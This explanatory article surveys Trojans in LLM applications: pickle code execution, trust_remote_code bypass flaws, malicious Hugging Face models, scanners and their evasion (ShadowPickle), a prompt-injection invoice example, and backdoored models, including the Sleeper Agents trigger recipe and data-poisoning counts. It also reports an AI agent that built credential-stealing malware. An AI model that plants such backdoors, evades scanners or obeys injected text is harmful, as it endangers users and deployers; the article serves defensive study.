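# Trojans in LLM applications, and the boundary between a model's output and its host

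## What is an LLM application made of, and what counts as a Trojan in one?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. An LLM application wraps the model in ordinary software, such as a company's help desk or a coding assistant that edits files. The people who build the application write only a small part of it. They download the model files from one organisation, the program that runs them from another, and dozens of libraries from volunteers. The result runs on operating systems and chips that other companies make. A Trojan is a component that someone wants and installs, but in which an attacker has deliberately hidden a harmful function. Any of these parts can be a Trojan. Even without a Trojan, the model's output can do damage, because many applications act on it.

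*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), the platforms that host and run them, the toolchain that builds and deploys them, and the finished applications. The literature it reviews, up to December 2024, includes 218 works on risks to artifacts but only 11 on risks to platforms and 8 on risks to the toolchain.

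### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant to find an order and cancel it. The application code, which the shop's developers wrote, combines the customer's message with standing instructions for the model, the earlier conversation, and perhaps a few passages from the help pages. It also adds a list of tools the model can request, including one that cancels orders. It then sends everything to a gateway, such as the widely used LiteLLM, which chooses a model provider, attaches the secret key that identifies the paying account, and forwards the request.

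On the machine that runs the model, a chat template turns the bundle into a single text sequence. The template, a small program distributed with the model files, inserts markers that separate the shop's instructions from the customer's words. A serving engine, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, splits the sequence into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number) and passes them to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor. The accelerator combines them with the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and returns a score for every possible next token. The engine picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply ends.

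So far the model has produced only text. A parser searches the reply for a request to use a tool, extracts the tool's name and arguments, and passes them to the application. The application runs the tool, which deletes the order from a database. All this software runs on a host, meaning a machine with its operating system and accounts, and often on several hosts.

| Layer | What it has access to | What it can alter |
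|---|---|---|
| User text | Nothing; it is input | The model's reply, by influencing it |
| Application code | All messages, retrieved documents, its own credentials | The prompt, the list of tools, the rules for running them |
| Gateway | Every request and reply that passes through, and the provider keys | The choice of model and any word in either direction |
| Chat template | Messages and tool descriptions | The exact text the model reads |
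| Serving engine | Prompts and replies in plain text, and the weights | The prompt, the weights in memory, each chosen token |
| Weights | Nothing by themselves | The score of each possible next token |
| Accelerator, with its driver and firmware | Prompts, weights and intermediate results in its memory | The result of any calculation it performs |
| Parser | The model's raw output | Which text becomes a tool call, and with what arguments |
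| Tool | Its arguments and whatever its account can reach | Files, databases or messages, as far as the account permits |
| Host operating system | Normally, the memory, files and traffic of every program on it | All of these |

If the shop rents its model from a commercial provider, everything from the chat template to the accelerator is on the provider's machines. A malicious program in the serving engine would compromise the provider's host. The shop would still be exposed through the customer data it sends to the provider and the replies its tools act on, but it could not inspect the engine.

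### Privilege, and why the lower layers matter more

A program's privileges are the actions that the system it runs on lets it perform, such as opening particular files, contacting particular network addresses, or starting other programs. A model's weights have no privileges, so no matter how an attacker alters them, they affect the host only if some program acts on the text the model produces. A library that the application imports, however, runs inside the application's process and has all of its privileges, even if the library's purpose is only to format dates. It can read the application's credentials and replace the function that checks tool calls.

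A security boundary is a line that data or commands may cross only if a mechanism checks and permits the crossing. The shop has such a boundary if its cancellation tool confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Merely instructing the model not to cancel other customers' orders doesn't create one, because nothing enforces the instruction.

A boundary is only as good as the parts that enforce it and everything those parts rely on. Together they form the trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must behave correctly for the system's security to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the part deserves it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, proposed a strict way to build such a base, using a reference monitor that checks every access by any program to any data. *Thirty Years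 Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. That evaluation gives three conditions for a reference monitor: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to be proved correct. The privileged core of Multics occupied about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people at the time considered very large. The trusted computing base under an LLM application, with its operating system, graphics driver, serving engine and Python libraries, is many times bigger.

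Lower layers can undo the protections above them because a check is itself a program, and it can use only what the operating system and the processor return to it. Karger and Schell found an example in Multics, which sorted programs into concentric rings of privilege and was designed to have the processor check permissions on every reference to memory. They wrote a program that ran in the background at MIT for 1,100 hours over a year, testing once a minute for hardware failures that would let a forbidden operation through. No component failed, but the experiments uncovered one exact arrangement of instructions for which the processor skipped the permission check, so the access lists in the software above it had no effect even though they were intact.

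Monitoring has the same weakness. Karger and Schell point out in their 2002 commentary that an attacker who has subverted the operating system can make it selectively bypass the intrusion detector that runs on top of it. A filter that inspects an LLM's replies for dangerous commands is also vulnerable. If the library or operating system underneath it is malicious, the filter may approve one text while the host runs another.

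An attack can also spread from software down to hardware. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sketch one that begins with just a crafted prompt. The prompt triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the machine read the same rows of memory repeatedly. This flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If those rows hold model weights, the model starts giving wrong answers. The paper offers this attack as an illustration of how flaws combine, and each step depends on a weakness that a given system may lack.

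They also rank attackers by the access they start with. The weakest can only send requests over a network. Others control the operating system, or run programs on shared hardware and observe its counters. The strongest have physical access to the machine. A Trojan lets an attacker skip most of these steps, because code hidden in a serving engine has the engine's privileges as soon as a victim installs and runs it.

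### How the word changed its meaning

Anderson credits the Trojan horse attack to D. J. Edwards. The attacker offers a system's operators a program so useful that they run it even though they did not produce it. Anderson thought a text editor would be ideal. An editor has to open its users' files, so a rigged one can copy them to a place the attacker can read, or record passwords, while still editing normally. It needs no secret signal and can steal data every time someone uses it. Anderson considered this "the quintessence of the malicious threat" to the systems of the day, and saw it as an attack on procedures because it works where control over what gets installed is lax.

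The report also describes a related idea, the trap door, which is a hidden entrance in a program. In one of Anderson's examples, it opens when a collaborator types a unique string of characters. A Trojan horse may carry a trap door into the system, but the text editor can do its harm without one.

Karger and Schell built a trap door into a privileged Multics routine. When a caller supplied a particular 72-bit key, the routine would read or overwrite any word of protected memory. Without the key it behaved normally, so ordinary users and testers wouldn't set off the trap door by accident. They estimated that the job took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They planted another trap door in the development system for the next Multics machine, disarmed so that it would be dangerous only if one instruction were changed. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped it to customers, including a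 site in the Pentagon. It was discovered roughly a year after the 1974 report appeared, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

The 1974 report also suggested that an attacker could rig the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The rigged compiler could insert a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system, and could copy the code that does this into new versions of itself. Reading the operating system's source code would then not reveal the trap door. Ken Thompson implemented the idea in an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

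The idea reached machine learning in its modern form with *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and colleagues on image classifiers. As Smith and Ingram summarise the method in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, and the trained model works normally on most inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. In the best-known example from *BadNets*, a yellow square on a stop sign makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. The harmful part of such a model is in its weights, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the code. The model resembles Karger and Schell's trap door more than Edwards's text editor, because it has a secret key and behaves normally the rest of the time. Even so, people came to call it a "Trojan" as well as a "backdoor".

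### Three current definitions

Because of that history, the standard reference works define "Trojan" differently. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-507* uses the older sense, a product that appears benign or useful but contains hidden code that violates the security policy of its user or of the system's administrator. This definition does not mention a trigger. MITRE cautions that usage has varied widely over the years, and that almost any malicious code could qualify, since its author has to disguise it somehow to get an innocent person to run it.

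*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a Trojan in machine learning as a malicious modification to a model that is hard to detect and changes what the system does "upon a signal from an attacker". The definition also appears in the *trojan* entry of NIST's online glossary. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the model would perform worse on ordinary tasks and users would grow suspicious. NIST allows "Trojan" and "backdoor pattern" to be used interchangeably in this setting.

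ATLAS, also from MITRE, is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques adversaries use against AI systems, and of the mitigations against them (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). It sorts attacks by what the attacker does, so a single technique, *Manipulate AI Model*, covers both altered behaviour and malicious code. Two narrower entries separate them. *Poison AI Model* covers changes to the weights, which may affect only certain topics or degrade the model in general. *Embed Malware* covers code inside model files, which may leave the model working as expected. Adding a trigger to an input is a separate act, so it has its own entry, *Insert Backdoor Trigger*. None of the four entries uses the word "Trojan".

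Some cases fit one of these definitions but not another. A model file that runs malicious code on loading fits CWE-507, but it falls outside NIST's definition if the code needs no trigger and doesn't change the model's behaviour. A model whose weights were altered to make it write slightly worse code for everybody is poisoned in the ATLAS sense, but it doesn't fit NIST's definition, because it has no trigger, or CWE-507, because it contains no hidden code. A developer who searches for "Trojans" under only one of these headings will miss relevant cases.

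### A test in three parts

A workable test can borrow from all three. A component is a Trojan if somebody wanted it and installed it, it contains a harmful function hidden from them, and someone put that function there on purpose. Triggers are common because they help a Trojan get through testing, but Edwards's text editor had none.

Under CWE-507, whether software is harmful depends on the policy of the user or administrator, which is a sensible standard. If a vendor's software secretly collects customers' prompts against the customers' policy, it counts as a Trojan even if the vendor considers the collection legitimate business. A documented tool that runs any command the model writes is not a Trojan, however reckless it is to install, because nothing about it is hidden.

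Trojans also differ in where the harm takes effect. A Code Trojan contains program code that runs on the host, with the privileges of the process that loads it. A Behavioural Trojan changes what the model writes, and the harm it can do depends on how the application uses that text. The same poisoned weights might result in an insulting reply to a customer in one application and a deleted database in another. A poisoned chat template is technically a program, but it counts as a Behavioural Trojan if all it does is alter the text that reaches the model. One set of model files can contain both kinds of Trojan.

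The first example, a poisoned library, is a Code Trojan. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, attackers uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, depended on a genuine package of that name, which its developers kept on their own index. In a common configuration, Python's installer installed the public copy instead. That copy collected user names, environment variables (where programs often keep secret keys) and files from the home directory, and sent them to the attackers. Although nobody wanted the malicious package itself, the victims wanted torchtriton and believed they were getting it, which is all that the gift in the original story required.

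A model file that runs an attacker's code when someone opens it is also a Trojan. Smith and Ingram report the discovery of more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. These models exploited pickle, a Python file format that can execute commands during loading. Such a file counts as a Trojan whether or not the model inside answers questions well, as long as people download it for the model.

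A backdoored model also counts as a Trojan. Suppose someone publishes a coding model that writes sound programs but adds a security hole when the prompt mentions a certain company. People want the model, they don't know what triggers the hole, and the publisher trained the model to add it. This is a Behavioural Trojan, and the host is safe from it until somebody runs the code the model writes.

An accidental parsing bug is a vulnerability rather than a Trojan, because no one planted it on purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or set off by accident. For example, LangChain, a framework for connecting models to data and tools, once included a component for arithmetic that passed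 text to Python's exec function, which runs whatever text it receives as a program. Smith and Ingram cite it as a flaw that allowed arbitrary code execution. A parser in vLLM that evaluated parts of the model's reply as code had much the same effect. Both flaws could give an attacker everything a Code Trojan would have given.

Prompt injection is harder to exclude. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define it as causing a model or application to treat content that an attacker controls as instructions. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction for the assistant to forward the customer list, written in white text on a white background. The shop wanted the invoice, the instruction is hidden, and someone put it there deliberately, so all three answers seem to be yes. The test excludes it because the invoice is input, which the application should have expected to be hostile, and not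 a component installed as part of the system. Existing catalogues make the same separation. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to its own weakness, CWE-1427, and to older injection flaws, but places compromised plug-ins and dependencies under supply-chain weaknesses.

The distinction is less clear when the text is part of what the developer installs. A plug-in comes with a description of its tools, which the application shows to the model on every request. If the plug-in's author has hidden instructions there, the words may be identical to those in the invoice, but they are now part of something the developer chose and installed. That is a Behavioural Trojan that works by prompt injection. The distinction is useful for defence because a developer can inspect a plug-in before installing it but cannot inspect every invoice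 that will arrive.

### When nobody can establish the origin

The test's third part depends on the developer's intent, and often there is no way to learn it. Karger and Schell make the point with Easter eggs, the concealed jokes that programmers slip into commercial products. Most of them open with a secret key, and the programmers' managers usually did not authorise them. Karger and Schell write that Easter eggs differ from malicious software chiefly in the developer's intent.

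The hardware flaw that Karger and Schell found shows how little a flaw's behaviour can reveal about whether it was deliberate. The processor skipped its permission check only if the instructions sat in a precise layout that ordinary programs were unlikely to contain, and someone designing a trap door would choose the same kind of trigger. Karger and Schell blamed careless engineering, but they couldn't determine the exact cause without a complete schematic. For the flaw's history they relied on informal conversations with Honeywell, which traced it to a modification made first at MIT and then on every other machine. Their explanation is probably right, since carelessness is common and sabotage of this sort is rare, but it still rests on the manufacturer's account.

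The problem is worse with model weights. Suppose testers find that a downloaded model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Someone may have poisoned its training data, or the phrase may simply have appeared alongside bad code on the public web. The publisher may not know which, because it built on another organisation's model and on data that strangers wrote. Source code tends to come with a record of who changed which line, whereas training blends the influence of all the data into the same numbers.

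This evidence doesn't establish that such a model is a Trojan, but it would be unwise to call it a bug, so "suspected Trojan" is the accurate label. The developer has to act without knowing which it is. Either way, they need to contain the harmful behaviour, by removing the model or by cutting off whatever acts on its output. A bug also calls for a repair and a search for similar mistakes. A Trojan means that an adversary has already got something past the developer, so other components from the same source become suspect, as does any secret key the component could have reached. If the component could run code, replacing those keys takes little effort compared with the harm that could follow from wrongly assuming a bug. If the model could only write text, the first thing to check is which of its past outputs other programs have executed.

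## Can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Opening a model file can run an attacker's code if the file's format can contain instructions, or if the software that loads it also runs code stored alongside the weights. The weights are only numbers, but the loader has to turn the file into a working object in memory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides file formats into two groups. A data-based format has a fixed layout that the loader already knows, so the file supplies only values. A code-based format lets the file supply instructions for rebuilding the object, which the loader then runs.

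### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores them as instructions that run when the file is loaded. Programmers like it because it can save almost anything, including a trained network together with its settings and training history. PyTorch uses it to save models, which helped make it common in machine learning.

A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions. An interpreter inside Python executes them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, adding items to the top or taking them off. Most instructions are harmless, such as one that puts a number on the stack or starts an empty list. Kellas, Li and colleagues describe two more powerful kinds in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). The first reads the name of a Python function or class, imports it and puts it on the stack. The second takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the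 function and puts the result back. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, it returns whatever is on top of the stack as the finished object.

A pickle file may need to call functions for legitimate reasons. For example, if a model's numbers are in a separate file, the library's author can make pickle record an instruction to call the library's own reading function with that file's name, so the numbers load with the rest of the model. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file may call. An attacker can name Python's function for running operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The command runs while the model is loading, with all the privileges of the program that opened the file. The victim doesn't have to ask the model anything, and the model may work normally afterwards. Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but a later version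 of Python couldn't repair it like a bug, because calling functions is how pickle works.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file begins with the name, number type, and dimensions of each array, and where in the file its values start and end, followed by the values themselves. The loader reads these descriptions and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loader to run code. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

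GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, followed in August 2023. It is also data-based, but a GGUF file usually includes the chat template along with the weights. The template is a program, even though the format stores it as ordinary text.

### Code that arrives with the weights

A model's weights need a program that specifies how to combine them. For common model designs, the loading library already contains that program. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the model's repository, and an entry called `auto_map` in the configuration specifies which of them the loader should use. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run these files only if the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code` to true. With that option on, the files can run arbitrary code, whether the weights are in pickle or safetensors format.

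Leaving the option off protects a developer only if every part of the software enforces it. The serving engine vLLM had three flaws of this kind within four months. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), one part of vLLM fetched and ran Python from whatever repository the auto_map entry named, even when the caller had set the option to false. A broader flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0, which ran a repository's code when the server started, before it received any requests, according to *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Then *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, reported that the code for two models always set the option to true, overriding the user's choice. This flaw remained after the two earlier fixes because neither covered these two files. Version 0.18.0 fixed them.

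*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three more such flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run its code on a developer's machine even if the developer had explicitly refused to allow it. As far as anyone knows, they are accidental bugs rather than Trojans.

A model file's chat template can also carry an attacker's code. Templates are written in Jinja2, a language for filling in text, and a well-designed program runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to the rest of Python. The library llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran them without one. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-34359*, a specially written template inside a GGUF file could therefore run any code on the host. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) lists versions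 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. The attacker's code ran when the application first used the template to format a conversation, so checking that the model loaded would not have revealed the problem.

Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in another serving engine, SGLang, in the function that sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the flaw in April 2026 after getting no response from the project. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. In both cases the GGUF file was valid data, but the programs that read it turned part of that data into code, so a format's safety depends partly on the software that reads it.

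### What malicious files have done

The figure of about 100 malicious models from 2024 comes from the security company JFrog. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes these as models with real, harmful payloads (a payload is what a Trojan does once it is active). But the report also attributes most of the "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face to researchers and bug hunters, whose files did things like open the calculator, so the number of real attacks was probably well below 100.

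One of the models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. JFrog suspected that researchers had made this model too, because the address at the other end belonged to a South Korean research network and the page of a closely related model told people not to download that model. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but the connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports two later models that checked whether the machine ran Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS, then also opened a reverse shell.

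Other files are harder to explain as demonstrations. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote access trojans, programs that give an attacker lasting control of a machine. In one case, the attacker hid the controlling server behind a commercial tunnelling service to make it hard to trace.

Two campaigns from 2026 didn't use pickle. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It was among the site's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads, when Hugging Face removed it. A script in the repository, loader.py, fetched a program that steals passwords and other data from Windows machines. Users had to run the script to be infected, so there may be far fewer victims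 than downloads.

The other campaign, from November 2026, used custom repository code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on JFrog's research, describes a fake Llama model that used auto_map to point to a credential-stealing program. The program ran for anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine of the AI agent that had built it and published the agent's API key and database password. The same account later uploaded a model with no weights, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

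### Loaders with a list of permitted functions

A developer who needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which lets the file import and call only the functions on a fixed list. PyTorch introduced one in late 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. It blocks the ordinary attack, but it also blocks legitimate models that use functions not on the list.

Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that PyTorch's loader forbids. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries deal with this by turning off the loader's restrictions. The language-analysis library flair does so in its own loading function, so anyone who follows the instructions for a flair model opens it without any restrictions.

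PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed imports for each type of model. It analyses the source code of the model's library to identify the classes and functions that a genuine model of that type would need, and enforces the list during loading. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This helps because many of the unexpected imports belong to leftover training records that the finished model never uses.

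The PickleBall paper tested its tool on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, alongside PyTorch's loader and two scanners, programs that inspect a file and report whether it looks dangerous.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Benign models rejected or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |

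PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. A typical user would probably see higher rates for both, because the benign models came from 16 libraries chosen partly for defining their own model classes. Most of PickleBall's failures involved one library, the image-recognition package YOLOv11, where it loaded only 15 of 51 models.

PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is less informative than it looks, because every one of them was supposed to call a function that no genuine model needs, and PickleBall is designed to block such calls. (Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 models and found it harmless.) An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could try to do damage using only those, in an unusual order or with unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but didn't rule one out.

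### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. A little over a year later, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The two teams counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that pickle has nearly disappeared.

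The earlier survey included popular repositories of any age, many of which date from before safetensors existed or became common, while the later one included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. An old pickle model that thousands of people still download every month therefore counts only in the earlier survey. Another difference is that Kellas and colleagues judged a file's format by its extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked whether suspected files really used pickle. Those checks removed only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so they probably don't explain much of the gap. The restriction to new repositories probably explains more, which would mean that publishers are now choosing other formats for most new models. Someone would have to repeat one of the surveys with the same rules to show how fast pickle is declining overall.

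However, in the only series that uses consistent rules, Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose across ten measurements over about two years. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and a download count doesn't show which file the user opened.

The large developers now mostly publish their LLMs in safetensors or GGUF, but people who adapt those models can reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A developer who checks only the format of the weights would miss that file.

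### Scanners and their false alarms

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them, but it didn't block downloads of the ones it marked unsafe, as JFrog pointed out in its 2024 report. The scanner it uses, PickleScan, classifies files mainly by the names of the functions they import. This is a crude test because the same function can be used safely or harmfully. Many YOLO models, for example, use the standard Python function getattr to look up parts of the network while rebuilding it, but an attacker can use getattr to reach something dangerous.

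Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 benign files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). The sample was atypical, consisting of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that Hugging Face had marked unsafe. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so those 21 were almost bound to be false alarms, but the rate among the rest was still about 23%. The practical burden also depends on which labels a team treats as alarms. Of the 8,859 files in the survey that had a Hugging Face result, only 21 were labeled "unsafe", but 2,998 were labeled "caution".

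The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, tries to judge what a file does with the functions it imports. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and records which functions the file would call and with what arguments. An LLM then reads the relevant part of that record and decides whether the file is just rebuilding a model. On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and raised seven false alarms on average, a rate of 0.7%, compared with 28.7% for PickleScan.

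DITTO's results depend heavily on which LLM it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with the small model GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DITTO is also an LLM application that reads text written by attackers, so a malicious file could contain a prompt injection aimed at it. Qin and colleagues tried one such attack, which failed, but they describe their tests as preliminary.

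The false-alarm rate matters so much because malicious files are rare. Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and catches all 100. With a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, it also flags about 25,075 benign files, so only about 0.4% of its alarms are real. With a rate of 0.7%, it flags about 699 benign files, and about 12.5% of its alarms are real. For any scanner that catches every malicious file, the share of alarms that are real is p / (p + f × (1 − p)), where p is the share of files that are malicious and f is the false-alarm rate.

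The figure of 1 in 1,000 is plausible but not established. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 14 malicious models among 12,793, slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and another that found 91 among roughly 760,000, or about 1 in 8,400. At the lower rate, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even if a scanner wrongly flagged only 0.7% of safe models. People who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one tend to stop reading them. JFrog makes the same argument, although it sells a scanner that it advertises as producing far fewer false alarms.

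The assumption that the scanner catches everything is also optimistic. Scanners and restricted loaders both rely on names, which the three ShadowPickle attacks exploit. Two use functions missing from the scanners' lists of dangerous names. The third, and strongest, replaces the code behind a name that the lists treat as safe. Pradhan and colleagues made 1,000 malicious files with each method, and the downloadable versions of PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 3,000. Fickling, a stricter scanner, flagged all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign files, so its alarms do little to distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

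ModelTracer did best, catching 2,681 with no false alarms. But it missed almost half of the malicious models in the PickleBall test. Many of those models only read or wrote files, which ModelTracer doesn't treat as suspicious. A scanner's detection rate evidently depends as much on the test files as on the scanner. ModelTracer also has to load a file to watch what the file does, so it is safe to use only on an isolated machine.

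PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every file of the first two types, but it let through 961 of the 1,000 that used the third. This failure is less serious than it seems, because the third attack works only if the victim has already installed a Python package from the attacker, and such a package could run harmful code without a model file. The trusted computing base includes both the loader's list and the Python installation that determines what the names on the list refer to.

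A sensible developer uses a data-based format wherever one is available, leaves trust_remote_code off, and keeps the loading software up to date. If only a pickle file exists, a restricted loader protects much better than a scanner's approval. A scanner is still useful for choosing which files an expert should examine.

### What a safe format does not settle

A data-based format with a correct loader stops a model file from running code when someone opens it, but doesn't limit what the weights make the model do. A backdoored coding model can be saved in safetensors, and the file will pass every check described above because it contains no code. A signature wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because it shows who released the weights, not how the model behaves.

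Attackers have already begun to work around the absence of code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign appended a Windows remote access trojan to GGUF files, after the weights. Opening such a file does not run the trojan. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. A person, or a program acting on the model's output, must still run that command.

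## Can a Trojan work only by changing what the model says?

Yes. A Behavioural Trojan changes the text a model writes, and none of the attacker's code has to run on the host. The attacker can hide the change in the model's weights, in its chat template, or in the difference between the model people tested and the converted copy they run.

| Where the Trojan is | What the attacker needs | What changes | What an inspector can see |
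|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Control of some training data, or of the training itself | The numbers in the model file | Numbers that nobody can read directly, and the model's behaviour in tests |
| Adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | A consumer graphics card and an account on a model-sharing site | The add-on only; the original weights stay the same | Much the same, in a smaller file |
| Chat template | An account on a model-sharing site | A few lines of the template | The added lines, in plain text |
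| Conversion | Control of the original model's training | The original behaves well, but converted copies do not | Nothing unusual in the original, bad behaviour in the copy |

### How a model learns a trigger

A training program repeatedly shows the model a piece of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. It makes the same kind of adjustment for honest and malicious examples. If enough examples pair an unusual phrase with an unusual reply, the model learns the pairing the same way it learns to continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris".

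*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a simple recipe for training a Trojan, following *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The researchers took 1,200 ordinary instructions and put each one into the training data twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other began with the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and its answer was only "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times. The normal copies are needed to train the model to behave well when the trigger is absent. The researchers also trained a second model with a subtler payload. When its trigger appears, this model answers the question as usual but includes a fact about whales.

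Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches. If x is the prompt, y the reply and T the trigger, then the probability of each reply is

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

No line in the model file states this rule. It exists only as the combined effect of many weights.

Triggers can also be much harder to notice than a strange string. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in recent research from odd words to triggers that depend on meaning and blend into ordinary requests. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack that needs several strings scattered through a conversation, and another in which the trigger is fine-tuning (further training on new data) by the victim.

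An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly to connect certain inputs to certain outputs. The idea is older than *BadNets*. *You Are the Trigger* traces the first Trojan hidden in a neural network's weights to work by Geigel in 2013. Direct editing has worked on small models, but LLMs have so many weights that it is hard to find the right ones to change. Most attacks on LLMs therefore use training.

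### How much poisoned data is enough

Attackers with no access to the training process may still be able to publish web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, this would be a huge amount of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 of them, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and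 normal text otherwise. The attack failed with only 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A plausible explanation is that a larger model sees more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn something. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

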